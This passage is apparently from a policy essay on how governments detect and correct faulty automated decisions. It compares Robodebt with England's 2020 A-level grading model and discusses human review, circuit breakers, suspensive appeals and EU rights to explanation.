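Robodebt therefore took more than four and a half years to correct from the first pilot, or a little over three from the full launch. Discovering the fault took little of that time. Government lawyers had identified it before the first wrong debt was issued, and the government took almost three years to act after the press reported it.

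### Counting the damage

Redress has taken even longer. In 2020 the government announced it would refund or cancel the affected debts, and it returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and puts the total the government had to repay or write off at A$1.751 billion.

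Victims also brought a class action and received about A$112 million from it in 2022. Their lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024. On 4 September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, bringing the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025). According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, and the lawyers expect the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, which would be 13 years after the pilot.

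The formula describes Robodebt only loosely. At 20,000 notices a week, the department would have sent about 3.3 million between September 2016 and November 2019, more than four times the number of debts Carney counts. Either the department did not keep up that pace or most notices did not lead to a debt. The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Every debt based on averaging alone lacked a legal basis, although some of the people charged had been overpaid.

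The totals give some idea of how many more people were affected because of the delay. The online system had raised averaged debts against about 99,000 people by late January 2017, and the scheme eventually reached 526,000. The earlier figure excludes people with debts from the pilot and from a manual version of the scheme, so the true increase was smaller than the totals suggest. Even so, most of the victims probably received their debts after the fault was public knowledge.

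### England's 2020 A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that most English students take at 18, and university places usually depend on them. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Students were instead to receive the grades they would most likely have achieved (Ofqual, *Executive summary*, 2020). Ofqual, the exams regulator, had schools submit a grade for each student and rank the students within each grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification*, 2020).

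Ofqual expected teachers to grade generously, so it used a statistical model to standardise grades across schools. The model started from the grades earlier students at the same school had achieved in the subject. It adjusted these for differences between how that year's students and the earlier students had done in previous exams, then assigned the resulting grades in the order teachers had ranked their students.

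Suppose the model allocated two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds to a class of 20. If the teachers had awarded five As, the students they ranked third, fourth and fifth got Bs, however good their own work was. In very small classes, where past results were a poor predictor, Ofqual relied more on the teachers' grades. That tended to help private schools, which had more small classes.

Before the results came out, an email warned that the method would base students' grades on their school's record rather than on individual merit, and that improving schools would suffer. The email appears in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a collection of emails released under freedom of information law.

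Students received their results on 13 August, and the press reported that the model had lowered nearly 40% of the grades that schools had submitted. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and parents, head teachers and members of parliament complained. On 17 August the authorities decided to award the schools' own grades (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Students kept the model's grade if it was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

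Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged that the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. He did not say that the model had miscalculated, and it is hard to tell how many of its grades were wrong because there were no exam results to compare them with. After the reversal to schools' grades, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* was well over a third, up from about a quarter in 2019, so many students probably received better grades than they would have earned in an exam. Public pressure can remove a system quickly even when no one has shown that its replacement is more accurate.

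The A-level grades arrived all at once, so the number of wrong grades could not grow. Waiting longer would still have made them harder to put right, because universities were filling their places. Some students had their grade restored after their course was full.

### Why one took days and the other years

| | Robodebt | A-level grades |
|---|---|---|
| Full launch | September 2016 | 13 August 2020 |
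| Public outcry | December 2016 to January 2017 | From the first day |
| Error stops | 19 November 2019 | 17 August 2020 |
| Redress | Refunds announced in 2020; compensation payments expected into 2028 | Higher grades with the reversal; some university places already gone |

The students could compare their results with what their teachers had recommended, and by the end of the first day they knew that others across the country had been affected in the same way. Robodebt's notices, by contrast, did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, and some people first heard about their debt from a debt collector.

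It also mattered that the students learned their grades on the same morning. They already knew each other, and each school had many people with the same complaint. Robodebt reached many people too, but in weekly batches and one household at a time.

Each group had a shared grievance, but the students could recognise theirs more easily. A student whose grade fell because of other people's past results had something obvious to blame. A welfare recipient might wonder whether she had filled in a form wrongly years ago, and ministers were encouraging the public to see people like her as cheats. Holmes wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals".

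The two groups' resources are harder to compare. Not all the students were well off, and those at struggling state schools had particular reason to complain. But the students had teachers who knew the system, and many had parents who could call a member of parliament. Robodebt's victims were on low incomes or recently had been, and many lacked the means or ability to use an online system.

The biggest difference may be how easily each government could back down. Ofqual already held the schools' grades and could substitute them at once. The Australian government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and it had no lawful way to review so many files so cheaply. Admitting the error would also mean paying refunds, and each month of averaging added to them, so the government had more and more to lose by stopping.

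Robodebt took much longer to correct than Ofqual's A-level grading model, but computing speed does not explain the difference. Ofqual's model produced hundreds of thousands of grades for release in a single morning and was dropped after four days. Robodebt sent far fewer notices in a week, and its arithmetic was simple enough to do on a pocket calculator.

Speed still affects the total harm, because the formula multiplies volume by delay. Under Robodebt, the Australian department issued as many notices in a week as it had previously carried out reviews in a year, an increase of about 50 times. Measured from the full launch, Robodebt's delay was nearly 300 times as long as Ofqual's. On these figures, the gap between the two cases in government response time was larger than the increase in the department's pace of work from automation.

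The department could send so many notices only because automation had replaced the officers who used to check each file and talk to the recipient. This also made a quick public reaction harder, because those officers might have noticed the false debts, and without them recipients had to find and prove the errors themselves.

Two cases cannot prove that these conditions matter more than speed. Every condition favoured the students, so there is no way to tell which was decisive. Other differences between the cases might explain the result just as well. Scotland had withdrawn its moderated grades two days before England published, which gave English students a precedent. In Australia, officials misled the Ombudsman when an honest answer might have ended the scheme.

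Robodebt shows that visibility is not enough by itself, since the scheme survived weeks of hostile coverage. A better test would be a system that wrongly cut benefits for many poor people on the same day, with the old payment rates still on file. If a government restored the payments within a week, the students' money and connections would seem less important than they do here.

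## Stopping a decision before it takes effect

Robodebt's victims and the A-level students could object only after the decisions had reached them. A government can avoid this by requiring an official to approve each decision, or by delaying decisions long enough for somebody to notice a mistake. Both take time, and the wait sometimes harms people it does not protect.

### Sixty-three seconds a case

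Legislators who worry about automated decisions have mostly turned to human approval. What it can achieve depends partly on how long the official has. Take again a program that makes 20,000 decisions a week, and suppose that ten officials do nothing for 35 hours a week but approve them:

10 officials × 35 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 20,000 cases = 63 seconds a case

In 63 seconds an official can read the proposed decision and glance at a document or two, but can't phone an employer or work out someone's fortnightly income from payslips. Giving every case ten minutes would take about 95 officials, before allowing for leave or meetings. An agency that bought the program to save on staff is unlikely to hire them.

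Software can help officials use their limited time by picking out the doubtful cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. In the simulation, an AI system flags possible errors before the agency authorises a payment, 80% of the flags mark a real error, and an official needs five minutes to check each flag. At that rate, the ten officials could check 4,200 flags a week and find 3,360 errors, which would be most of the errors if 4,000 of the 20,000 decisions were wrong.

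However, the 80% and the five minutes are assumptions. The simulation also treats only some errors as detectable, such as mistakes in data entry, because the AI has access only to the case file. Officials who check flags don't look at the unflagged cases, so those are decided without human review.

The officials could instead spend their 350 hours on a random sample. If the agency held back the whole week's decisions and the officials spent an hour on each of 350 of them, the sample would have a 97% chance of containing at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of cases. Sampling is a good way to find a fault in the program's rules, which recurs from file to file, but it does very little for a claimant whose file contains a one-off mistake.

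### What reviewers do with a program's advice

More time helps only if officials can recognise a bad recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents from around the world that assume they can. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

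Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption. People are prone to automation bias, meaning they defer to an automated system and check less for themselves. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from a risk assessment tool's scores, but typically to detain people the tool would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining to reviewers how a program reached its recommendation doesn't reliably help, since explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

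Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a poor program look safe and then takes the blame for its mistakes. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. The detective was careless, but the department's leadership chose to give him that tool.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that is not allowed to change any is not worth consulting.

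The evidence on deference is more mixed than Green's article suggests. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

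The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a poor prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a machine or a person. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor this selective pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more wary.

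A survey experiment with 124 police officers also found no general deference. The officers tended instead to accept advice that confirmed what they already thought. This is still a problem for human approval, because a reviewer who shares a program's prejudice will miss the errors it causes.

The largest recent test of this comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They used the results to train two kinds of AI, a "generic" one that took account of gender and nationality and strongly favoured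 men, and a "fair" one that left both out.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well. Some decided alone, and the rest had advice from one of the AIs. Those with the generic AI were told beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were still as likely to follow its advice as those with the fair AI were to follow theirs, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people also overrode it to suit their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

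The EU Policy Lab (2025), which belongs to the same research centre, concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. But the design doesn't show that the professionals simply deferred to the AI. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported that the professionals followed its advice in 55% of cases. With two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the AI would often have agreed with it by chance. The professionals also earned only a few euros, and a wrong choice didn't harm anyone's career.

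### Conditions for useful review

These studies may disagree partly because of who took part in them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like their real work. When studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker.

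Officials have caught errors made by automated systems. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores each call for the risk that the authorities will later have to remove the child from home. A technical fault had given some families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had also heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so they could check the score against other information, which an official who saw only the score could not have done.

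Useful review therefore depends on familiar work, independent information and enough time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites findings that time pressure can increase over-reliance on automation, and evidence that people rely on it less when they have to answer to others for their decisions. Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. In an experiment using a data dashboard, participants who had heard about the system's errors checked its figures more carefully, but those who had heard about their own responsibility did not.

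How the program presents its advice also matters. Green sees promise in making officials record a preliminary decision before they see its recommendation. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested another idea on people matching online content to the legal provision it might breach. Some received a recommendation with a conventional explanation. Others used "evaluative" AI, which sets out evidence for and against the options and leaves the choice to the user. When the AI was wrong, those using evaluative AI were substantially more accurate.

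Everyone in that experiment found irrelevant answers easier to spot as errors than near misses. The odds of choosing the right provision were about ten times as high when the AI had picked an irrelevant one as when it had made a near miss. Officials who approve benefit decisions should expect the same, and most of a good program's errors are probably near misses.

Software can also help reviewers check cases. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can give the creditor a default judgment, but someone should check the claim first. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, and cut the time they took by over 25%. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and about half as many errors when checking the debtor's address. A 25% time saving would let a reviewer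 do about 84 seconds' worth of reading in 63 seconds, which would help but still not leave time for a phone call.

Officials are unlikely to stop a wrong decision if they see nothing to check. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses what could go wrong with Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. It calls the promise that caseworkers keep their discretion a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may think that a fixed-rule program simply implements the law and so lacks the biases of a system that learns from data. An agency could test for this cheaply by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many its officials catch. Green makes a similar proposal, under which agencies would have to publish evidence that their form of oversight works and could not use a program until the public had reviewed and approved the case for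 it.

Human review may not answer Danaher's objection even if reviewers catch errors. He argues that reviewing a program, where it is possible at all, takes expertise that ordinary citizens lack. Citizens and the judges who hear their appeals would depend on specialists to tell them what the program had done. He doubts that either group would feel confident enough to challenge the specialists, in which case human review would lead back to rule by experts.

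The objection is stronger against a model that combines hundreds of factors than against a formula as simple as Robodebt's. It also leaves out that a minister can dismiss an expert reviewer and a committee can question her, so, unlike with a program, there is still a person to hold accountable. That doesn't make the decision any easier for the claimant to understand, and Danaher is right that an official's approval gives the claimant no power of her own.

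### Five seconds in Chicago

A pause can start automatically, without an official noticing a problem first. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading when prices move too far.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the four and a half minutes after 2:41 p.m., the price of the E-mini fell by more than 5%.

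At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased, and buyers came back. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. It might have turned without the halt, but the timing suggests that the halt helped.

The halt did not cover individual shares, and the market as a whole never fell far enough to trigger the wider halt then in force. As traders withdrew, some shares lost almost all their buyers. By 3 p.m. more than 20,000 trades had been made at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' value moments earlier, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which is a form of redress few benefits agencies could offer.

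US regulators have since introduced pauses for individual shares and lower thresholds for the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies. The 7% rule halted the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

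A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two thresholds were so close, traders had a strong reason to sell after the first halt, before the market closed. The market closed early twice in four days, and the authorities suspended the rule.

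Benefits agencies can't simply copy this, because a fall in prices is much easier to detect than an unjust decision. A price is a single public number, updated by the second, that everyone can compare with yesterday's close. The exchange doesn't need to know why the price fell or whether the fall was justified. To recognize an unjust refusal, someone has to know what the claimant was entitled to, and the evidence may be in papers she keeps at home. The agency's figures also don't show that refusing her was a mistake.

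An agency can still watch for signs that something may be wrong. It could halt a program when the share of refusals doubles in a week, when tribunals overturn more than a set proportion of its decisions, or when it suddenly sends out many times the usual number of notices. Robodebt's full launch would have met the last condition immediately. These checks would not detect a steady bias against one group. A lawful change in the eligibility rules might also meet all three conditions, so someone would have to be able to restart the program quickly.

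The effects of a halt also depend on what is being halted. Traders keep their shares while the market is closed. If an agency halts a program that pays benefits, people go without money, but if it halts one that cuts benefits, they keep the benefits they had.

### Making the state wait

Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO), a person who objects to a decision against her, or sues to have it annulled, generally stops the authority from enforcing it while the dispute lasts. This is called suspensive effect. She usually has a month to object and does not first have to show that the decision is wrong.

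An agency that can enforce a decision at once loses nothing if an objection goes unanswered for a year. If it must deal with the objection first, delay holds up its own enforcement, so it has a reason to hurry. But each objection holds up only one decision, so a faulty program can keep producing wrong decisions against people who don't object.

The exceptions are wide. Objections don't suspend demands for public charges and costs, or urgent orders by police officers. Other statutes can remove the suspensive effect for whole classes of decision. An authority can also order immediate enforcement in a particular case if the public interest, or another party's overriding interest, requires it, though it must normally justify this in writing. The person affected can then ask a court to restore the suspension. The court weighs that person's interest in delay against the interest in immediate enforcement,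 and considers who is likely to win.

Suspension also doesn't help when the authority refuses someone's first application. She had no payment before the refusal, so suspending it still leaves her without one, and she has to ask a court for an interim order instead.

Germany makes one of these exceptions for basic income support for job seekers, a benefit that recipients live on. Disputes about it go to the social courts, whose separate procedural code also makes suspensive effect the default. But the statute on basic income support removes that effect for decisions that withdraw or reduce the benefit, so a recipient who objects to a cut loses the money immediately unless a court intervenes. Recipients do have a protection that Robodebt's victims could not count on, because an objection to a demand for repayment of past benefits normally delays collection.

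In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York residents challenged the practice of ending welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required a hearing before the payments stopped. Justice William Brennan reasoned that an eligible recipient who loses her benefit while she waits may have nothing to live on, and will have to look for food when she should be preparing her case. Recipients had to receive notice with reasons and a chance to present their evidence in person and question hostile witnesses. The person deciding the case at the hearing could not be the one who had made the original decision.

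Justice Hugo Black predicted in his dissent that the ruling would hurt the poor. He argued that if a government couldn't easily stop paying someone, it would investigate longer before it started to pay. His warning is reasonable for any rule that protects existing recipients, because people still waiting for a first payment have no benefit for the rule to preserve.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend the same protection to disability benefits, which do not depend on a person being poor. It told judges to consider what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce an error, how much a further safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

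Several programmes still have this protection in their rules. A household that receives SNAP normally gets at least ten days' notice of a cut. If it asks for a hearing within that time, it can keep its old benefit until the hearing decision or until its current eligibility period ends. If it loses, it owes the difference, and fear of that debt probably deters some people who would have won. Ten days is also very short for someone who has moved house, can't read the letter or is in hospital.

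### Delays that grow with the opposition

An objection under section 80 stops one decision completely but does not change the program. Objections could also delay a change to the program itself, with a longer delay the more people object. Agencies in many countries already invite public comment on a draft rule before it takes effect, but the number of objections does not usually determine when the rule takes effect.

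The most exact example comes from Lido, a financial service that pools deposits of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and earns a return on them. Holders of a token called LDO vote on changes to Lido's software. Depositors hold a different token, stETH, which represents their share of the pool, and for years they had no formal way to resist a change that put their money at risk. In 2025 Lido introduced Dual Governance, which lets depositors delay such a change by locking up their stETH in protest.

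Below 1% of all stETH, the protest adds nothing to the ordinary waiting period of a few days. If *R* is the percentage locked up, then between 1% and 10% the delay in days is:

delay = 5 + 40 × (*R* − 1) ÷ 9

If holders lock up 5.5% of the stETH in protest, the delay is therefore 25 days, and at 10% it reaches the maximum of 45. If more than 10% is still locked up after 45 days, LDO holders can't carry out any changes until the protesters have had the chance to take their money out.

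The scheme is appealing because widespread alarm can delay a decision long enough to find out what is wrong, while one person with a small stake can't. But a single investor with enough stETH can also trigger the delay. When Dual Governance started, the required 1% of the stETH was worth roughly $200 million. One investor with that much could have triggered the delay, while thousands of small depositors who together held half as much could not. LDO votes are also weighted by holdings. This is closer to a shareholders' meeting than to democratic equality, in which each person's objection would count the same.

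A public agency would have to count people instead of money. If a new formula would reduce benefits for 50,000 recipients, 500 objections would delay it by five days and 5,000 by 45 days under Lido's thresholds. The agency would have to check that each objection came from a real person affected by the formula, especially now that AI can quickly write thousands of plausible letters. It might also want a lower threshold where recipients are ill or isolated, because fewer of them will manage to object.

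A less obvious drawback of mandatory delays is that they also hold up repairs. At the end of September 2021, a faulty software update caused Compound, a lending service on the same blockchain, to give some users far more of its own token, COMP, than they were due. The developers soon knew about the error, but any change to the software required about seven days of review, voting and waiting, and nobody could stop the payouts in the meantime. On 3 October someone triggered a routine transfer that released another 202,000 COMP, then worth more than $60 million, into the faulty program.

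The seven-day wait was meant to protect users from a hasty or dishonest change, but it also delayed the correction of the error. A public agency with a fixed waiting period for every software change would have the same problem. It could avoid this by making programs quicker to stop than to change. For example, an ombudsman might be able to suspend a new formula within an hour, while any replacement would still go through the full procedure. The agency would need a fallback in the meantime, such as last month's payment rates.

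### Choosing between speed and delay

The right arrangement depends on how urgent the decision is, whether it can be reversed, and how much harm an error would do. A decision should take effect at once when waiting would be harmful and a mistake would do little harm or be easy to correct. It should take effect after a delay, with a right to object, when a mistake would do serious harm and the person affected is likely to notice it in time. Prior approval is worth the burden when nobody could undo the harm, or when those affected are unlikely to object. When a decision is both urgent and hard to undo, such as removing a child from a dangerous home, an official has to act immediately, and the order should lapse within days unless a court confirms it.

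A rough calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let *e* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that a delay would catch, *h* the harm from a wrong decision that later redress can't repair, and *d* the harm of holding up a right one. Leaving staff costs aside, delay is worthwhile when:

*e* × *c* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *d*

Suppose a family that says it has no food claims a $300 emergency payment. Assume that 10% of such claims are false, that a few days' checking would expose half of those, and that the agency never recovers money paid in error. Checking before paying then saves an average of $15 per claim. That justifies the delay only if the harm to an eligible family is valued at less than about $17, and several days without food does much more harm than that. The agency should pay immediately and check afterwards. If a fraud ring flooded the system until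 60% of claims were false, the threshold would rise to $225 and the answer would be less clear, so a sudden surge in claims would be a sensible trigger for a short automatic pause.

Suppose an agency uses a program to propose which people should lose a benefit of $1,000 a month, and 10% of the proposed cuts are wrong. Delaying every cut by a month would catch 80% of the errors, but the agency would lose $1,000 for each correct cut it delayed. The delay makes sense only if a wrong cut does more than $11,250 of irreparable harm on average. Some evictions may do that much harm, but many cuts won't lead to an eviction.

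People with a good case are more likely to object, so the threshold is lower if only those who object get the delay. If 40% of objectors are right, it falls to $1,875, and a family that misses a month's rent could easily lose more than that. On these figures, benefits should continue for anyone who objects, as they do under SNAP.

In Robodebt's pilots, most people never replied, and their silence was little indication of whether the department was right. Before a cut takes effect on anyone who hasn't responded, an official should therefore try to reach them by some means other than another letter, and then decide whether to approve it. If 2,000 of the week's 20,000 decisions were cuts and half of those drew no reply, the ten officials would have 1,000 files to review, with 21 minutes for each.

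## Notice, explanation and individual appeal

Few agencies seek out people who haven't replied to a letter. The person affected usually has to start the challenge herself and take it through several steps, and it can fail at any of them.

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an idealised challenge in six steps. Someone learns of a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, and considers whether to object. If she objects, she argues for a change, the other side gives its reasons for the decision, and somebody rules on the dispute. If she wins, the remedy may be a new decision, compensation or a change to the system.

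Suppose Ana, who lives in an EU country, applies for a housing benefit worth €200 a month, open to people who earn less than €1,800 a month. She earns €1,600, but in March her employer also paid her €600 in overdue wages. The agency's program treats March as a typical month, puts her income at €2,200 and rejects her application. The only reason given in the letter is that her income is too high.

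Diakopoulos distinguishes an explanation, which tells someone how a decision came about, from a justification, which argues that it was acceptable. In Ana's case, the explanation is that her March income exceeded the limit. The agency might justify the refusal by saying that one recent month is easy to check and reflects what people need now. Ana could dispute the facts, by showing that she doesn't normally earn €2,200, or the rule, by arguing that one month is too short a period. The factual challenge is usually easier to win, because an official who handles appeals can often correct a figure but not change a rule.

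### Learning of the decision

Ana at least received a letter. It didn't mention a computer program, so she may assume that an official looked at her bank statements and made a judgement. If she does, she has no reason to suspect that the same mistake has affected other people.

She could look for information on the agency's website, but an Australian review suggests that she might not find much. In Australia, 64 statutes authorise 23 federal agencies to let computer programs make decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked whether a member of the public could find out which of these agencies do so. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, OAIC staff ran simple searches of each agency's website and read its AI transparency statement and its plan for publishing information under freedom of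 information law.

Of the 23 agencies, four disclosed that they automated decisions, including the tax office and Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits. Nine referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. The four that disclosed it didn't clearly explain how they used automation, and none of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions.

An agency may have the power to automate decisions and never use it, so these figures don't mean that 19 agencies were hiding something. The OAIC looked for outside evidence, such as media articles, instead of asking the agencies what they did. It reported finding such evidence for two of the 19, though its appendix appears to mark three. One agency stated that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but the OAIC found that a program calculated fees in the agency's online portal. Both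 can be true because a fee calculator need not involve AI, but a reader of the statement could easily miss the difference between AI and other automation.

The legal news service Mondaq reports that from 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies will have to disclose when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people. Readers will be able to learn that an agency automates certain kinds of decision, but they won't know whether a program decided their own case unless the agency tells them.

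### Which decisions count as automated

Ana's legal rights depend on how much a human was involved in the refusal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it.

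When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Public agencies are more likely to rely on a law, which Article 22 requires only to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. A non-binding explanatory recital suggests that these should include human intervention and a chance to challenge the decision. What Ana can demand therefore depends a good deal on her country's legislation.

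An agency probably can't avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign each refusal. The National Law Review advises businesses that routine approval of a program's recommendation is unlikely to be sufficient, and that a reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from it. But Ana can't see whether the official spent an hour or five seconds on her file.

The EU Court of Justice closed off another way around the article in December 2023. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but wouldn't reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

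The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the law would have left people without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell them. The ruling concerned private contracts, but its reasoning seems to apply equally to a public agency that buys a risk score and refuses nearly everyone who scores badly, though a court would have to decide how strongly the agency relied on it. The judgment didn't entitle the woman to a loan, and it left German courts to decide whether national law could authorise the scoring.

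The United Kingdom has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that took effect in February 2026. The new rules allow significant automated decisions in most circumstances, with tighter restrictions where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

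A British applicant in Ana's position could therefore insist that a person review her case after the refusal, but usually not before it. These rules do not suspend the refusal while she waits. They also do not guarantee a good review, and the experiments on human oversight give reason to doubt that she would get one.

The EU may loosen its rule on automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to them, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions.

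### What an explanation has to contain

When Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision, Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies and regulators disagreed for years about what that meant. The Court of Justice answered the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit assessment suggested she might not pay.

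The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the company's interests against hers. A government could not exclude every explanation that involved a trade secret.

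If the agency told Ana that it would have approved her claim had her March income been €1,600, she would see at once what had gone wrong. The agency would not have to show her the program's code.

The ruling does not oblige the agency to defend its use of a single month's income. In Diakopoulos's terms, it gives her an explanation but not a justification, which she would have to seek under her country's administrative law. The phone customer also had to wait more than five years after an Austrian court found in her favour in 2019 before the Court of Justice settled what the company owed her.

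Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills the gap left by the word "solely" in the GDPR. It applies to a decision made "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an official took part, as long as the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not entitle her to a human review, a hearing or a new decision.

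It isn't clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the date those rules start to apply to the systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as migration and access to essential services. An applicant could argue that the list already identifies the systems that Article 86 covers. An agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended text does not resolve the point.

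The EU AI Act mostly exempts systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, but it gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring theirs into compliance.

Article 86 may not help Ana, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs. That definition probably excludes a program that only compares one month's income with a limit, and it would probably have excluded Robodebt's formula too. The GDPR covers these simple programs as well as AI systems, because even basic arithmetic on personal data is automated processing.

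### Explanations for auditors and for applicants

Canada's immigration department uses a program to sort visitor visa applications made from abroad, and Canada publishes far more about this system than most governments do about theirs. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the official documents with what applicants said about the process on Reddit.

The program sorts applications by complexity and automatically approves eligibility for some of the straightforward ones. An officer then checks whether there are other grounds to keep those applicants out. Only officers can refuse an application, and the department says it doesn't show them the program's rules or its analysis of the case.

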